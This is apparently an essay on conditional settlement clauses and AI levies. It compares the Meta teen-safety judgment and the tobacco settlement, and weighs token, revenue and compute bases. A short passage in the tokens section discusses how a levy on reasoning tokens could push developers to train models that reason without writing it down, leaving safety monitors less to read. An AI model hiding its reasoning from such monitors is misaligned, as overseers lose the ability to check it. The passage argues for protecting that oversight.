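The press reported different totals, partly because the parties did. According to the amounts that PPC Land takes from the executed documents, each of ten yearly instalments has a guaranteed part of $1,165,662,174.56 and a contingent part of $502,402,600.77, counted across all 51 jurisdictions. The sums over ten years are:

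| Payment | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed instalments | 11.66 |
| Separate settlement of older privacy claims | 0.46 |
| States' costs | 0.08 |
| **Guaranteed total** | **12.19** |
| **Contingent instalments** | **5.02** |

The contingent money is about 30% of the instalments and 29% of everything Meta might pay. Connecticut's attorney general gave the same guaranteed figure, $12.19 billion, while the District of Columbia's said $12.1 billion. Meta announced $18 billion, with $12.7 billion guaranteed, according to Gioino (2026), in *Don’t praise Meta ‘for what the court orders them to do’*. Meta was probably including Texas, which settled separately for $1 billion. American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) puts the two deals at about $18 billion combined. Meta's announcement (2026) calls on TikTok and YouTube, but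 not Snap, to follow its example, although the judgment requires all three.

If a state has not reached the trigger by the end of the ten-year term, it forfeits its contingent instalments, whatever effort it made, and Meta keeps the money. A state that sued all three companies and lost would receive the same amount as if it had done nothing. Under the tobacco settlement, that state would have had a good case that it had been diligent.

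A new app can also cause the condition to fail if it works much like the others and, for four months in a row, has at least 5 million teenage users who spend at least 30 minutes a day on it. If a state gives a rival more favourable terms on comparable claims, it must offer Meta the same terms. Without that rule, Meta's rivals could wait for the states to tire and then settle cheaply.

Once the three rivals are bound, Meta must pay more, lengthen the night-time block, and cut teenagers' time to 60 minutes on each app and 120 minutes overall. It may still want that outcome. The contingent instalment of $502 million a year is about 0.2% of Meta's current advertising revenue, which PPC Land puts at an annual rate near $237 billion. Meta would come out ahead if binding TikTok and YouTube protected profits worth more than the instalment plus whatever the tighter limits cost. Joseph McNally, a lawyer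 quoted in Daily Journal's *Meta settlement could reshape social media addiction litigation*, called the clause strategic because it helps keep Meta's own safety changes from putting it at a disadvantage.

### What the rivals have done since

TikTok was the first to follow Meta, settling with a single state about a month later. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, reports that Alabama receives $116.2 million up front and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with TikTok. Law360's *TikTok To Pay At Least $100M, Curb Teen Use In Alabama Deal* gave a lower, rounder figure in its title. TikTok borrowed the idea of a contingent payment from Meta, but its second payment depends on how many of the states that might sue it agree to settle, while Meta's depends on what its competitors accept.

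Some of the wording in TikTok's agreement is identical to Meta's, but Keller finds its product commitments "pretty weak" by comparison. If she is right, the Alabama deal may not count as equivalent, and Alabama, which also settled with Meta, might have to relax Meta's terms to match. Alabama's decision to settle with TikTok is still easy to understand. By Keller's averages, an attorney general who settled with Meta gets about $235 million for certain and $333 million if the condition is met. TikTok offered Alabama more than that $98 million difference immediately, and the payment didn't depend on Snap or YouTube.

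Other states have gone to court. Wisconsin sued TikTok, seeking restrictions like those Meta accepted, including a limit on daily hours, and TikTok promised to defend itself vigorously, according to WUWM's *Wisconsin Department of Justice sues TikTok, alleging harm to children*. Rhode Island sued TikTok on November 23, according to National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #518*. Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, said in an interview that Roblox, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube "are next", according to Schatz's *Connecticut AG*.

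It is uncertain whether the clause prompted these suits. States were already suing TikTok over its effects on children before Meta settled, and Meta's agreement would have encouraged more suits even without a bonus, because it showed that a large company would pay to avoid a verdict.

### Who has a reason to act

Gioino writes that the tobacco settlement "worked the opposite way" from Meta's, since the tobacco settlement reduces payments when outsiders take business and Meta's adds payments when outsiders come in. Financially, the two are closer than that, because a deal worth $17 billion that shrinks by $5 billion if rivals stay out is the same as a deal worth $12 billion that grows by $5 billion if they join. The settlements differ in which events change the payments and in who suffers while the parties argue.

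| | Tobacco settlement | Meta judgment |
|---|---|---|
| What changes the payment | Outsiders' share of the market | Whether three named rivals accept equivalent duties |
| Amount at stake | 17.83% of payments for 2003 | About 30% of the instalments |
| If a state tries and fails | It keeps its money if it was diligent | It gets none of the contingent money |
| If members lose no customers | No cut | Meta still keeps the contingent money |
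| Duration | Every year, without end | Ten years |

Both clauses give states a reason to act. Tobacco states had to protect money that was already theirs, which some states had built into their budgets or sold to investors. The work was routine, since they had to count cigarettes, collect deposits and sue companies that didn't pay. Meta's states can earn their bonus only by winning or settling cases against companies with excellent lawyers. Behavioural economists would expect people to work harder to avoid a loss than to earn an equal gain. However, a state that never receives a bonus doesn't lose money it had budgeted for, so a long dispute does less damage.

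Members have more mixed motives. A cigarette maker that lost sales to outsiders had good reason to claim a cut in its payments and little reason to help a state prove that the state had enforced the law. Meta has a reason to lobby for rules on its rivals, and published an open letter to them within hours of the settlement. But it also saves $5 billion if they refuse, so the judgment gives it no financial reason to help the states win their cases unless the competitive gain is larger. PPC Land considers Meta's incentives better for the public, because the states earn more by regulating more companies, whereas tobacco states came to depend on the sales of the companies they had sued. The criticism of the tobacco settlement is fair, but the dependence came mostly from payments that rise and fall with cigarette sales. Meta's instalments are fixed, and they could have been fixed with a tobacco-style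 adjustment too.

Neither clause charges outsiders anything. Cigarette makers outside the settlement felt the effect only through the escrow law that states were afraid to neglect, and TikTok feels it through lawsuits. An outsider can ignore both clauses if it expects to win in court or operates where no state can sue it.

Keller objects that a corporation is paying officials "a bounty" to impose particular rules on its competitors, and she found no precedent for this. An attorney general is supposed to sue TikTok because TikTok broke the law. When an average of $98 million depends on whether three companies accept Meta's rules, it is harder to tell whether a case was brought on its merits, and harder for the state to accept a different remedy that might suit YouTube better. The public has no say in the terms. The tobacco adjustment is less of a problem because it rewarded states for enforcing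 a law that their legislatures had passed and that applied to every outsider on the same terms.

### The choices for an AI settlement

State attorneys general have also begun to look at AI companies. When asked whether he expected several states to act jointly against frontier developers, Tong pointed to an open inquiry into OpenAI, though he spoke of first learning what the companies were concerned about. If such an inquiry led to a settlement, the developer would want to know what would happen if its competitors didn't sign.

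The parties must choose which event changes the payment. Market share is measurable, but they would have to agree on how to count AI output, and a developer could lose customers for reasons unrelated to safety costs. In the tobacco settlement, consultants decided whether the settlement was a "significant factor" in the lost market share, and their finding for 2003 sales came in 2006. Tying payments to whether listed rivals accept equivalent duties avoids the question of causation but creates a dispute over what counts as equivalent. Audits of social media apps can compare daily time limits in minutes, but two AI developers' tests for dangerous capabilities may have different tasks, pass marks and degrees of outside access. "Equivalent" would therefore leave as much room for argument as "diligent" did in the tobacco settlement.

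Deciding which companies to list is also difficult. An AI agreement that named DeepSeek and Alibaba would probably never trigger the payment, since no American state can make them sign. If the agreement left them out, the market would count as covered even while Chinese open-weight models kept gaining users. Meta's rule on new apps partly solves this by using a size threshold instead of names, but a threshold based on users has the same gap as the revenue thresholds in the American state laws.

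An all-or-nothing condition gives a state the least incentive at the start, when it has the most work to do. Suppose the state thinks each of three rivals has an even chance of being bound, independently of the others. The chance that all three will be bound is one in eight, so an average bonus of $98 million is worth about $12 million to the state. Binding the first rival for certain doubles the chance to one in four and adds another $12 million. Binding the third, once the other two have signed, adds $49 million. The last rival can also demand more in return for signing, because it knows that its signature releases the entire bonus. If the member instead paid a third of the bonus for each rival that signed, every signature would be worth about $16 million to the state at any stage, and the state would still be paid for partial success.

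A settlement could reward effort without repeating the argument over diligence if it listed the required acts in advance. For instance, a state might keep its full payment if it had collected 95% of a levy on outsiders, or had sued each one that owed money within a year, with an arbitrator's ruling due before the next payment. The states would lose some flexibility, and an official could meet the list while ignoring an outsider who found a way around it. These drawbacks would be acceptable, given that one year's enforcement took a decade to judge.

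For AI, it may be more useful to make a company's duties depend on what its rivals do than to make its payments depend on it. Under the Meta judgment, the company keeps to a two-hour limit now and accepts a tighter one only when its rivals are bound. An AI developer could likewise accept outside testing now and promise to slow the training of new models as soon as named competitors did the same. It would give up little if they refused. This would help most where each company is willing to hold back if the others do, because a binding conditional promise lets each commit without going first. In the earlier example with the $23 million gap, the government would still need a levy or a legal duty that applies directly to the outsider.

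## Setting terms for early signers, late joiners and existing products

A new levy falls hardest on companies that are already selling, and they can lobby against it or refuse to sign the agreement. Governments often win them over by grandfathering, which means permanently or temporarily exempting existing firms, sales or products from a new obligation. The exemption gets firms to sign sooner and reduces opposition, but it puts newer firms at a disadvantage because they pay the full charge while competing with firms that don't. The 1998 tobacco settlement included such an exemption, and small cigarette makers that signed early still benefit from it.

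### The exemption for small cigarette makers

The settlement offered the exemption to small makers that signed within 90 days of November 23, 1998. The parties had first agreed on 60 days and extended it by amendment, according to the *Master Settlement Agreement* (2014), a reprint that marks later changes. The full text in R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company's *Master Settlement Agreement* defines the exempt share as the greater of the company's 1998 market share or 125% of its 1997 share. An early signer owes nothing in a year that follows one in which it stayed within that share. If it grows beyond the exempt share, it owes

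*P* × (*s* − *e*) / *S*

where *P* is the total due from the four original members, *s* is the company's market share, *e* is its exempt share and *S* is the original members' combined share. The formula charges the company about the same rate per cigarette as the original members, but only on sales above the exempt share.

Suppose Americans buy 400 billion cigarettes a year, and a maker had 0.40% of the market in 1997 and 0.45% in 1998. Since 125% of its 1997 share is 0.50%, more than its 1998 share, the company can sell 2 billion cigarettes a year without paying. If it reaches 0.80% of the market, it sells 3.2 billion and pays on the other 1.2 billion. At the 2003 rate of $0.0167539 a cigarette, it owes about $20 million. A member with the same sales and no exemption owes about $54 million.

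The exemption also made membership cheaper than staying out. On the earlier assumptions about interest and the cost of capital, each dollar in escrow costs an outsider about 54 cents, so an outsider with the same sales would lose about $29 million. Joining on full terms would have cost almost twice that, but with the exemption, joining costs less than escrow until the company's market share passes about 1.1%.

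The Fifth Circuit's *S&M Brands Inc. v. Caldwell* (2010), which rejected a challenge from a maker outside the settlement, describes the exemption as a way to encourage small companies to sign. A critical brief, the International Center for Law & Economics' *Amicus Brief in Fifth Circuit Tobacco Master Settlement Case*, calls the inducements generous. The exemption alone does not explain the seventeen early signatures, because states were adopting the escrow laws at the same time, and roughly two dozen more companies joined later without the exemption.

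The limits on advertising and lobbying applied to early signers as strictly as to Philip Morris. The states gave up money but kept the restrictions, which is probably the best feature of the deal.

### An advantage with no end date

The settlement's exemption has no expiry date. In the example, it saves the company $33.5 million a year for as long as its share stays above 0.50%. At a discount rate of 10%, a permanent saving of that size is worth $335 million today. If the states had reduced the exempt share by a fifth of its original size each year, the company would have saved about $100 million in total and then paid like everyone else.

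An early signer pays the full rate on each extra cigarette above its exempt share, so the exemption saves it a fixed amount each year. The company can keep the money or spend it on lower prices. Vector Group, which owned the early signers Liggett and Vector Tobacco, said in its annual report for 2016 that part of its strategy was to exploit the "cost advantage" that the settlement gave them. Bloomberg Law's *JT Group to Buy US Cigarette Maker Vector for $2.4 Billion* (2024) reports the sale of the whole group to Japan Tobacco. The settlement treats a member's successor as a member, so a buyer can presumably inherit the exemption, though outsiders can't tell how much of the price reflects it.

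A company with no sales in 1997 or 1998 has an exempt share of zero, no matter how quickly it signs. A cigarette maker founded in 2000 could therefore never get the exemption its older rivals had.

### The price of joining late

After the 90 days, a company had to negotiate its entry with the attorneys general and pay, with interest, whatever it would have owed if it had signed in November 1998. Without back payments, a company could undercut members for years, build up its sales and then join without paying for those years. But the amount owed grows every year, so the rule also discourages companies that have already waited from joining.

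Escrow deposits were supposed to help companies that joined late make their back payments, but General Tobacco, which entered the market in 2000, hadn't kept enough on deposit. It had used the refund loophole, concentrated its sales in states outside the settlement, and disputed whether it counted as a manufacturer that owed deposits. By 2004 it had about 2% of the national market, the largest share of any company outside the settlement, according to the Sixth Circuit's *VIBO Corp., Inc. v. Conway* (2012).

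The Kentucky Court of Appeals' *Liggett Group, Inc. v. Commonwealth of Kentucky* (2007) sets out the terms on which General Tobacco joined. The company owed about $321 million in back payments. It paid $78 million from its escrow accounts and agreed to pay the other $243 million over twelve years at 5% interest. In equal instalments, that would be about $27 million a year on top of its regular payments. It also had to set aside each coming year's payments in advance and pledge its brand names as security. If it missed one of those advance payments, the whole debt would fall due.

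Five early signers, including Liggett, went to court because they thought these terms were too lenient, and they lost. The settlement requires back payments "within a reasonable period of time", and the trial court read that phrase broadly to encourage outsiders to join. The appeal judges agreed, although they thought twelve years was about the longest period that could count as reasonable.

The terms proved too harsh for General Tobacco. It paid about $600 million into the settlement, including about $200 million in back payments, according to Insurance Journal (2012), and then fell behind. Tobacco Law Blog's *General Tobacco MSA Challenge Rejected by Appellate Court* (2012) reports that the states agreed to ease the back payments but that other members objected. Under the settlement, if a state relieves one member of payments, the others can claim similar relief. The attorneys general never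 signed the easier deal, and General Tobacco sued them and its competitors and lost. Legal Newsline's *Sixth Circuit upholds national tobacco agreement* describes the company as defunct by the time of the 2012 ruling.

Equal treatment keeps members from seeking discounts and outsiders from holding out for a better offer. It also meant that the states couldn't rescue one struggling latecomer without risking everyone else's payments. General Tobacco deserves limited sympathy, since much of its debt came from deposits it had avoided or recovered. Its complaint about the early signers was stronger. It paid more per carton than some of them, and it said that officials had refused during the negotiations to disclose the size of the early signers' reductions because the information was confidential. The states would have lost nothing by publishing every member's exemption.

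If the government keeps the money from an AI levy, developers that join the agreement late don't need to make back payments, because they have already paid for their years outside. They do need to make them under a refundable deposit, and the government would have to make sure that the money stayed in the account.

### Existing AI models in Europe

Under the EU AI Act's 2024 text, developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring general-purpose models released before August 2, 2025 into compliance. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 27, 2026, delayed a separate deadline for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) calls this delay the most significant change.

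Those systems have a more generous transition rule. The duties start on December 2, 2027 for most of them and on August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market before its start date falls under the Act only if its developer significantly changes the design afterwards. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could stay outside the Act indefinitely, so its developer has a reason to keep the design even when a safer one is available. Developers of older systems that generate text or images had only four extra months, until December 2, 2026, to start marking their output as AI-generated.

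The two-year grace period for general-purpose models at least has an end, but developers now replace their models within months, so a model from July 2025 may be out of use before the duties apply to it. The European rule also postpones the duties, whereas the tobacco exemption excused early signers only from payments. A government that wants to reward early signers of an AI safety agreement could reduce their payments, as the tobacco states did, while requiring the same tests.

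A developer could exploit the two-year rule by updating an old model instead of releasing a new one. If the law treats every version as the same model, a 2025 model's exemption could still cover a far more capable version in 2027. If the law treats every update as a new model, the developer has a reason to put off even a security fix. As a compromise, the law could treat a model as new once its developer had used, say, a third as much computing power on further training as on the original. The regulator would have to count the computing power used across all updates, or the developer could split the work into pieces just below the limit.

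A developer could also abuse the start date by releasing a rough early version just before it, to qualify as existing, and finishing the model afterwards. Ending the exemption when a model becomes clearly better at dangerous tasks would close both gaps. The regulator would then need test results from the start date for comparison, so existing models would have to be tested despite their temporary exemption.

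### Exempting a company, a volume or a model

A levy on tokens could exempt a share of the market, as the tobacco settlement did, or a fixed number of tokens, or the models already on sale. The differences are large in a fast-growing market. Suppose a developer sells 10 trillion tokens in the scheme's first year, which is 2% of the market. Total sales triple each year and the developer keeps its share. At the earlier levy of $2.30 per million tokens, it owes:

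| Levy owed, $ million | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | 23 | 69 | 207 |
| 2% of the market exempt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 trillion tokens exempt | 0 | 46 | 184 |
| Existing models exempt, customers move to new ones | 0 | 55 | 207 |
| Existing models exempt, developer updates them instead | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth row assumes that existing models still handle a fifth of the developer's tokens in the second year and none in the third.

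Exempting a market share would be a serious mistake here. By the third year, the exemption would be worth $207 million to the early signer, and a newcomer with the same sales would pay that full amount. The tobacco exemption shrank in volume as people smoked less, but an AI exemption of the same design would grow with the market. Exempting a fixed number of tokens is the safest choice because the exemption would cover a smaller share of sales as they grow, and the government wouldn't have to decide when a model counts as new. The exemption would still need an end date in case growth stops.

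If the government based a token allowance on a future year, developers could inflate it by giving tokens away or having their own agents call their own models all day. The tobacco negotiators avoided this by using 1997, which had ended, and 1998, which was almost over. They also measured sales by the federal excise tax collected, which made them hard to fake.

If an exemption belongs to a company, a newcomer might also get it by buying a small early signer and selling everything through it. To prevent this, the allowance could lapse when a company changes hands, and related companies could share a single allowance. The settlement's definition of an affiliate, which includes any business with a 10% stake, would cover most simple arrangements, though probably not a contract under which one company sells another's model as its own.

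### Thresholds that spare small developers

Size thresholds, such as New York's $500 million in annual revenue, also exempt some companies, but they depend on a company's current size rather than on when it signed. A firm founded next year would therefore get the same relief as an older rival of the same size.

A revenue threshold can discourage growth. Suppose the threshold is $500 million, the duties cost $20 million a year, and a developer keeps 10 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales. Once it crosses the threshold, the developer needs about $700 million in revenue to be better off than it was just below it. To stay under, it might turn customers away or let a partner book some of the sales. A levy can avoid this jump by charging only for sales above the threshold, as the tobacco formula does. Testing is harder to scale with sales, although a law could phase in the more expensive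 tests.

Training compute is a better guide to danger than revenue, because a developer can train a powerful model before selling much. The EU Act presumes that a model is among the most capable, and applies its strictest duties, if training took more than 10^25 operations. California's threshold is 10^26. But if training methods became three times as efficient each year, a model trained just under a fixed limit in two years would match one that needs nine times as much compute today. Developers can also use far less compute by training a small model to imitate a large one.

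California's strictest duties apply only to developers that exceed both its compute and its revenue thresholds, so a developer can avoid them by staying below either one. Covering developers that exceed either threshold would close that gap, but it would also include some large companies whose models are harmless. Legislatures also face pressure to raise the limits. Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus* notes that the 2026 amendments extended some of the EU Act's privileges for small firms to small mid-caps, a larger class of company.

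A developer that grows past a threshold resembles a late joiner in some ways. Charging it for the years when it was exempt would repeat General Tobacco's bill and give it another reason to stay small. However, the developer may already be selling models that no outsider has tested. The law could give it 90 days to have them tested and require it to withdraw any that fail.

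## Choosing what to count in an AI developer's output

Even cigarettes turned out to be hard to count, because some smokers buy loose tobacco and roll their own, and a state has to convert the weight into cigarettes before it can charge for them. The Master Settlement Agreement treats 0.09 ounces of loose tobacco as one cigarette when working out what companies that joined late owe, and 0.0325 ounces as one in its other market-share calculations. NAAG (2026) publishes the size of the American market both ways. For 1999 it is 439.1 billion cigarettes at 0.09 ounces and 441.7 billion at 0.0325.

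That is under 1% of the market, but it matters a great deal to a company that sells loose tobacco. A pound counts as 178 cigarettes at one conversion rate and 492 at the other, so the deposit on it at the 2003 escrow rate would be either $2.98 or $8.25.

Relabelling was a bigger problem. In April 2009 the federal government raised its tax on roll-your-own tobacco from $1.10 to $24.78 a pound, but raised its tax on pipe tobacco only to $2.83. Makers began to label much the same product as pipe tobacco. The gap between NAAG's two totals depends only on how much loose tobacco companies reported as roll-your-own, and it implies that this amount fell from about 22 million pounds in 2008 to under 7 million in 2010.

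Cigar makers could avoid tax in a similar way. The tax on small cigars rose to about 5 cents each, while the tax on large ones was 52.75% of the maker's price, up to a cap. A maker selling a cigar for 5 cents could therefore cut the tax by about half by adding a little tobacco, which made the cigar count as large. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated in 2019 that the two shifts had cost the government between $2.5 billion and $3.9 billion since April 2009.

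Most of this tobacco tax avoidance was legal and required no concealment. The law taxed products at very different rates even though smokers could easily substitute one for another. AI products are much easier to redesign than cigars, so a levy on them needs a unit that developers can't escape by changing a label or a price list.

### The taxes legislators have proposed

American politicians proposed several AI taxes in 2026, mostly to help workers who might lose their jobs. None of those described here offers a discount for joining a safety agreement, but their sponsors had to choose a tax base and a rate. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists the options, from token and revenue taxes to charges on chips, cloud computing and the electricity that data centres use.

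Ramzanali also gives a reason to avoid taxing profits, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were not profitable and so paid no federal corporate income tax. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, used the same reasoning when he proposed a token tax in May. Common Dreams' *Progressives Demand AI Tax to Prevent 'Great Depression Levels of Unemployment'* quotes him arguing that such a tax works even if employers fire workers before AI companies make money.

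Casar's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) went to two House committees on August 6. The name "token tax" is slightly misleading, because the rate is a percentage of value. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that a company would pay the greater of 2% of the value of its tokens and 3% of its revenue from AI services and certain deals with affiliates. Both rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%.

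The revenue tax is larger unless the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue. The token tax therefore matters only for a developer that gives away, or badly underprices, more than a third of its output. Whether it would apply to such a developer depends on the wording. Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) refers to tokens that companies sell, while the summary in PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* applies the tax to the fair market value of tokens processed. Of the two, only a levy on tokens processed could reach free use and perhaps the developer's own use.

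| Proposal | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Casar's bill | Value of tokens, or AI revenue if that yields more | 2% or 3%, rising with unemployment |
| Gabriel Weinberg's offer for DuckDuckGo, his search company | Tokens his company uses | 10% |
| Andrea Salinas's bill | Electricity used by data centres over 1 megawatt | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour |
| Bernie Sanders's bill | Companies with at least $200 million in annual gross receipts | 50%, paid once, in shares |

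Osmonbekov reports Weinberg's offer, and Leddy describes the electricity tax in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, has also suggested taxing the gross receipts of American data centre operators. Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator, wants to tax tokens in commercial use and spend the money on apprenticeships, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026).

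Leddy quotes two Brookings economists, Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon, who warned that a specific tax on AI "would likely do far less than its supporters hope". They argued that it would slow adoption without necessarily raising much. That objection carries less weight against a levy on outsiders, because such a levy succeeds if every developer joins the agreement, even though it then raises nothing.

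### Tokens

Providers already record the tokens that each customer sends and receives, because they bill for them. A regulator could check a developer's figures against its customers' invoices. But the amount of text in a token varies, because each developer chooses its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The same document might come to 1 million tokens with one tokenizer and 1.2 million with another, so under a flat per-token levy the second developer would owe 20% more for the same work.

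A developer could also cut its bill by switching to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary, so that each token covers more text. Counting characters instead would prevent this. Images, sound and video would still need conversion rates, and each rate would give some developers a reason to move output between formats.

A levy on every token a model reads or writes can be far larger than a levy on only the tokens it writes, because an AI agent working through a long task rereads its earlier work at each step. If an agent takes 50 steps, reading 100,000 tokens and writing 1,000 at each, it reads 5 million tokens and writes 50,000. At $1 per million tokens, the levy would be $5.05 on everything and 5 cents on the writing alone. Providers typically store text that the model has just read and charge far less to use it again, so a levy on all tokens could exceed what the provider charges for the rereading.

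Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Providers bill for this text but often show the customer only a summary, so the customer can't check the count. A levy on the visible answer alone would miss most of the output. If a model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, the levy would apply to about 2% of what it wrote.

Counting reasoning tokens in the levy creates a safety problem. Developers monitor their models partly by reading the models' written reasoning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, acknowledges that stronger models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A charge on reasoning tokens would reward developers for training models that do more of this, which would leave monitors with less to read. Leaving written reasoning out of the levy would be safer, though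 the levy would then cover less output.

### Internal use and models that others run

A levy on sales doesn't cover a developer's use of its own models, which may be the use that matters most for safety. In September 2026 Anthropic described a study of more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at once on its internal platform, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). The company estimated that since August its Claude models had led 26% of its AI research and development and played some part in more than 90%.

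Some of the strongest models reach customers late or never. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. METR, the testing organisation, investigated how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is hard to see in the public models alone.

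A government could tax internal tokens as if they were sold at the price outside customers pay. It would then depend entirely on the developer's records, since there would be no invoices to check them against. There would also be no market price for a model that the developer doesn't sell. Casar's bill covers some deals between related companies, but there is no deal when a research team uses its own company's model.

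A levy on sales would collect nothing from a developer that publishes an open-weight model for other companies to run and sells no access to it. Casar's bill would charge a company that deploys an open-weight model if it uses the model to cut its workforce costs. That test suits a tax meant to offset job losses, but it is unrelated to safety.

Hosting companies that sell access to open-weight models are better placed to pay a safety levy. They bill by the token too, and if they owed the levy only on outsiders' models, they would have a reason to offer members' models instead. But a business that runs a downloaded model on its own machines would not owe the levy, and the developer may not know the business exists. The levy would raise the price of the model for casual customers and leave it free for anyone with enough hardware to run it, including the people most likely to misuse it.

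### Revenue, users and the place of sale

Revenue is easier to verify than tokens. Companies report it to tax authorities, auditors check it, and developers with shareholders have reasons not to understate it. It also avoids the tokenizer problem, because a customer's payment counts the same however the developer splits the text into tokens.

AI revenue is hard to separate from other revenue. For example, a company might sell office software for $20 a month, or $30 with an AI assistant, so its AI revenue is arguably $10. The company could raise the basic price to $29 and say that the assistant costs $1. A customer who wants both would still pay $30, but a 10% levy on AI revenue would fall from $1 to 10 cents.

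Sanders's bill would make companies turn their AI operations into stand-alone businesses that do nothing else, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026). Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity* reports that they would have 90 days to do so, and that an AI company could not share directors with a non-AI company or lend it money. This would make the accounts clearer, but splitting up Google would be a very expensive way to measure a levy. For most products, it would be enough to value the assistant at the price of the same model sold separately. When the developer doesn't sell the model separately, the law would need a fallback, such as a fixed share of the package price.

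The levy also needs a rule for where a sale takes place. Tax stamps settled this for cigarettes, but an American bank could buy AI access through an Irish subsidiary and let its New York staff use it. The developer of a chat app can usually tell roughly where its users are, but a developer that sells access to other software companies often deals only with their servers. Charging by the buyer's billing address is simple but easy to avoid. Using the final user's location is more accurate, but software companies would have to pass on figures about their own customers.

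The number of users is a poor base for the charge itself. Developers know how many accounts they have, but one account may belong to a teenager or to a company with a million customers. Anthropic's 30,000 internal agents would not be counted. A developer could also merge accounts or drop inactive ones before the count. User numbers work better as a threshold for consumer products, as in the Australian charge on platforms, because a user threshold covers popular free services.

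### Computing power

A levy on inference compute, the computing power used to run a model, avoids several of these problems. It covers hidden reasoning, free users and internal agents, and it applies to an open-weight model wherever somebody runs it at large scale. Data centre operators know how many chips they have and how busy those chips are, so the developer isn't the only source of data.

Counting chip-hours also requires a conversion, because a new chip does far more work in an hour than an old one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) therefore expresses limits in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip. Its proposed treaty would require monitoring of any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025. This conversion has the same weakness as the two weights for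 a cigarette, because chips that are equal at one task may differ widely at another.

A regulator also has to know what the chips are being used for, since the same hardware can train a model, run one or forecast the weather. Scher and colleagues want chips that can report this in a tamper-resistant way, and expect that until they exist, inspectors will need continuous physical access to data centres. That much monitoring may be reasonable for a treaty to prevent superintelligence, but it is a lot to require for a levy.

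Electricity is easier to meter, which may be why Salinas chose it. She expects her tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies about 176 billion kilowatt-hours. The rate is too low to have much effect on a decision to join a safety agreement, since an outsider would owe the $23 million from the earlier two-company example only if it used about 263 megawatts around the clock. The tax also depends on where the computers are, so a developer could avoid it by moving them abroad. Tax Foundation analysts quoted by Leddy made a similar point about Wyden's plan and a related Senate bill, which they said could drive investment in data centres overseas. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told Roll Call of taxing AI generally that "you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere". A levy on sales to American customers would apply wherever the computers are, so moving them would not reduce it.

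Training compute is the only one of these units that a government could charge for before a model has any customers. The charge would also apply to an open-weight developer that earns nothing. But only the developer knows the full figure, and outside estimates can be well off. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that people often overestimate the computing power behind the company's models. 机器之心 reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, and in many cases far fewer, including some that advanced the frontier.

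Most of the year's Claude models therefore fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's law, although one larger training run would make the law apply to the company. A levy per operation could also fall short. If a government had set the rate by assuming 3 × 10^26 operations per model, it would collect less than a third of what it expected from most of these models.

Charging for operations would also encourage developers to find ways to use fewer of them. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would restrict research on more efficient algorithms for that reason. A levy on compute without such a restriction would make this research more profitable. Developers would probably do most of it anyway, so the effect might be small, but it would work against an agreement on pacing.

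Distillation, training one model on the output of a stronger one, makes the figure even less reliable. If the stronger model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train and its imitator took 5 × 10^23, the imitator's developer would owe 1% as much at the same rate per operation. ChinaTalk prefers the broader term "drafting", from cycling, because followers also gain from efficiency tricks that the leaders have already shown to work and from cheaper versions of the same training data.

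A levy on tokens sold would cover the tokens an imitator buys from the stronger model's developer if that developer is outside the agreement. If the developer is a member, its tokens are exempt, and an outsider can use them to build a rival model without paying a levy on them. Adding part of the stronger model's compute to the imitator's total would be fairer, but the regulator would first have to prove where the training data came from, which is hard because the internet is full of text written by AI models.

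### Measured capability and the argument over perplexity

Since compute is at best a rough guide to what a model can do, a levy could try to measure ability directly. The most discussed measure in late 2026 was perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The test uses text that the model didn't see in training. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the tester notes the probability *p* it gave to the token that actually came. The score, called log-perplexity or loss, is the average over all *N* tokens:

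*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*

A lower score is better. At 0.99, the model gives the right token a geometric average probability of about 37%, and at 0.76 about 47%.

On November 22, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's scores and proposed that the industry use the measure. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* puts GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. When OpenAI upgraded to a model at about 0.76, that model began solving open problems in mathematics one after another. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits that none will cross until they reach specific milestones in understanding and monitoring AI.

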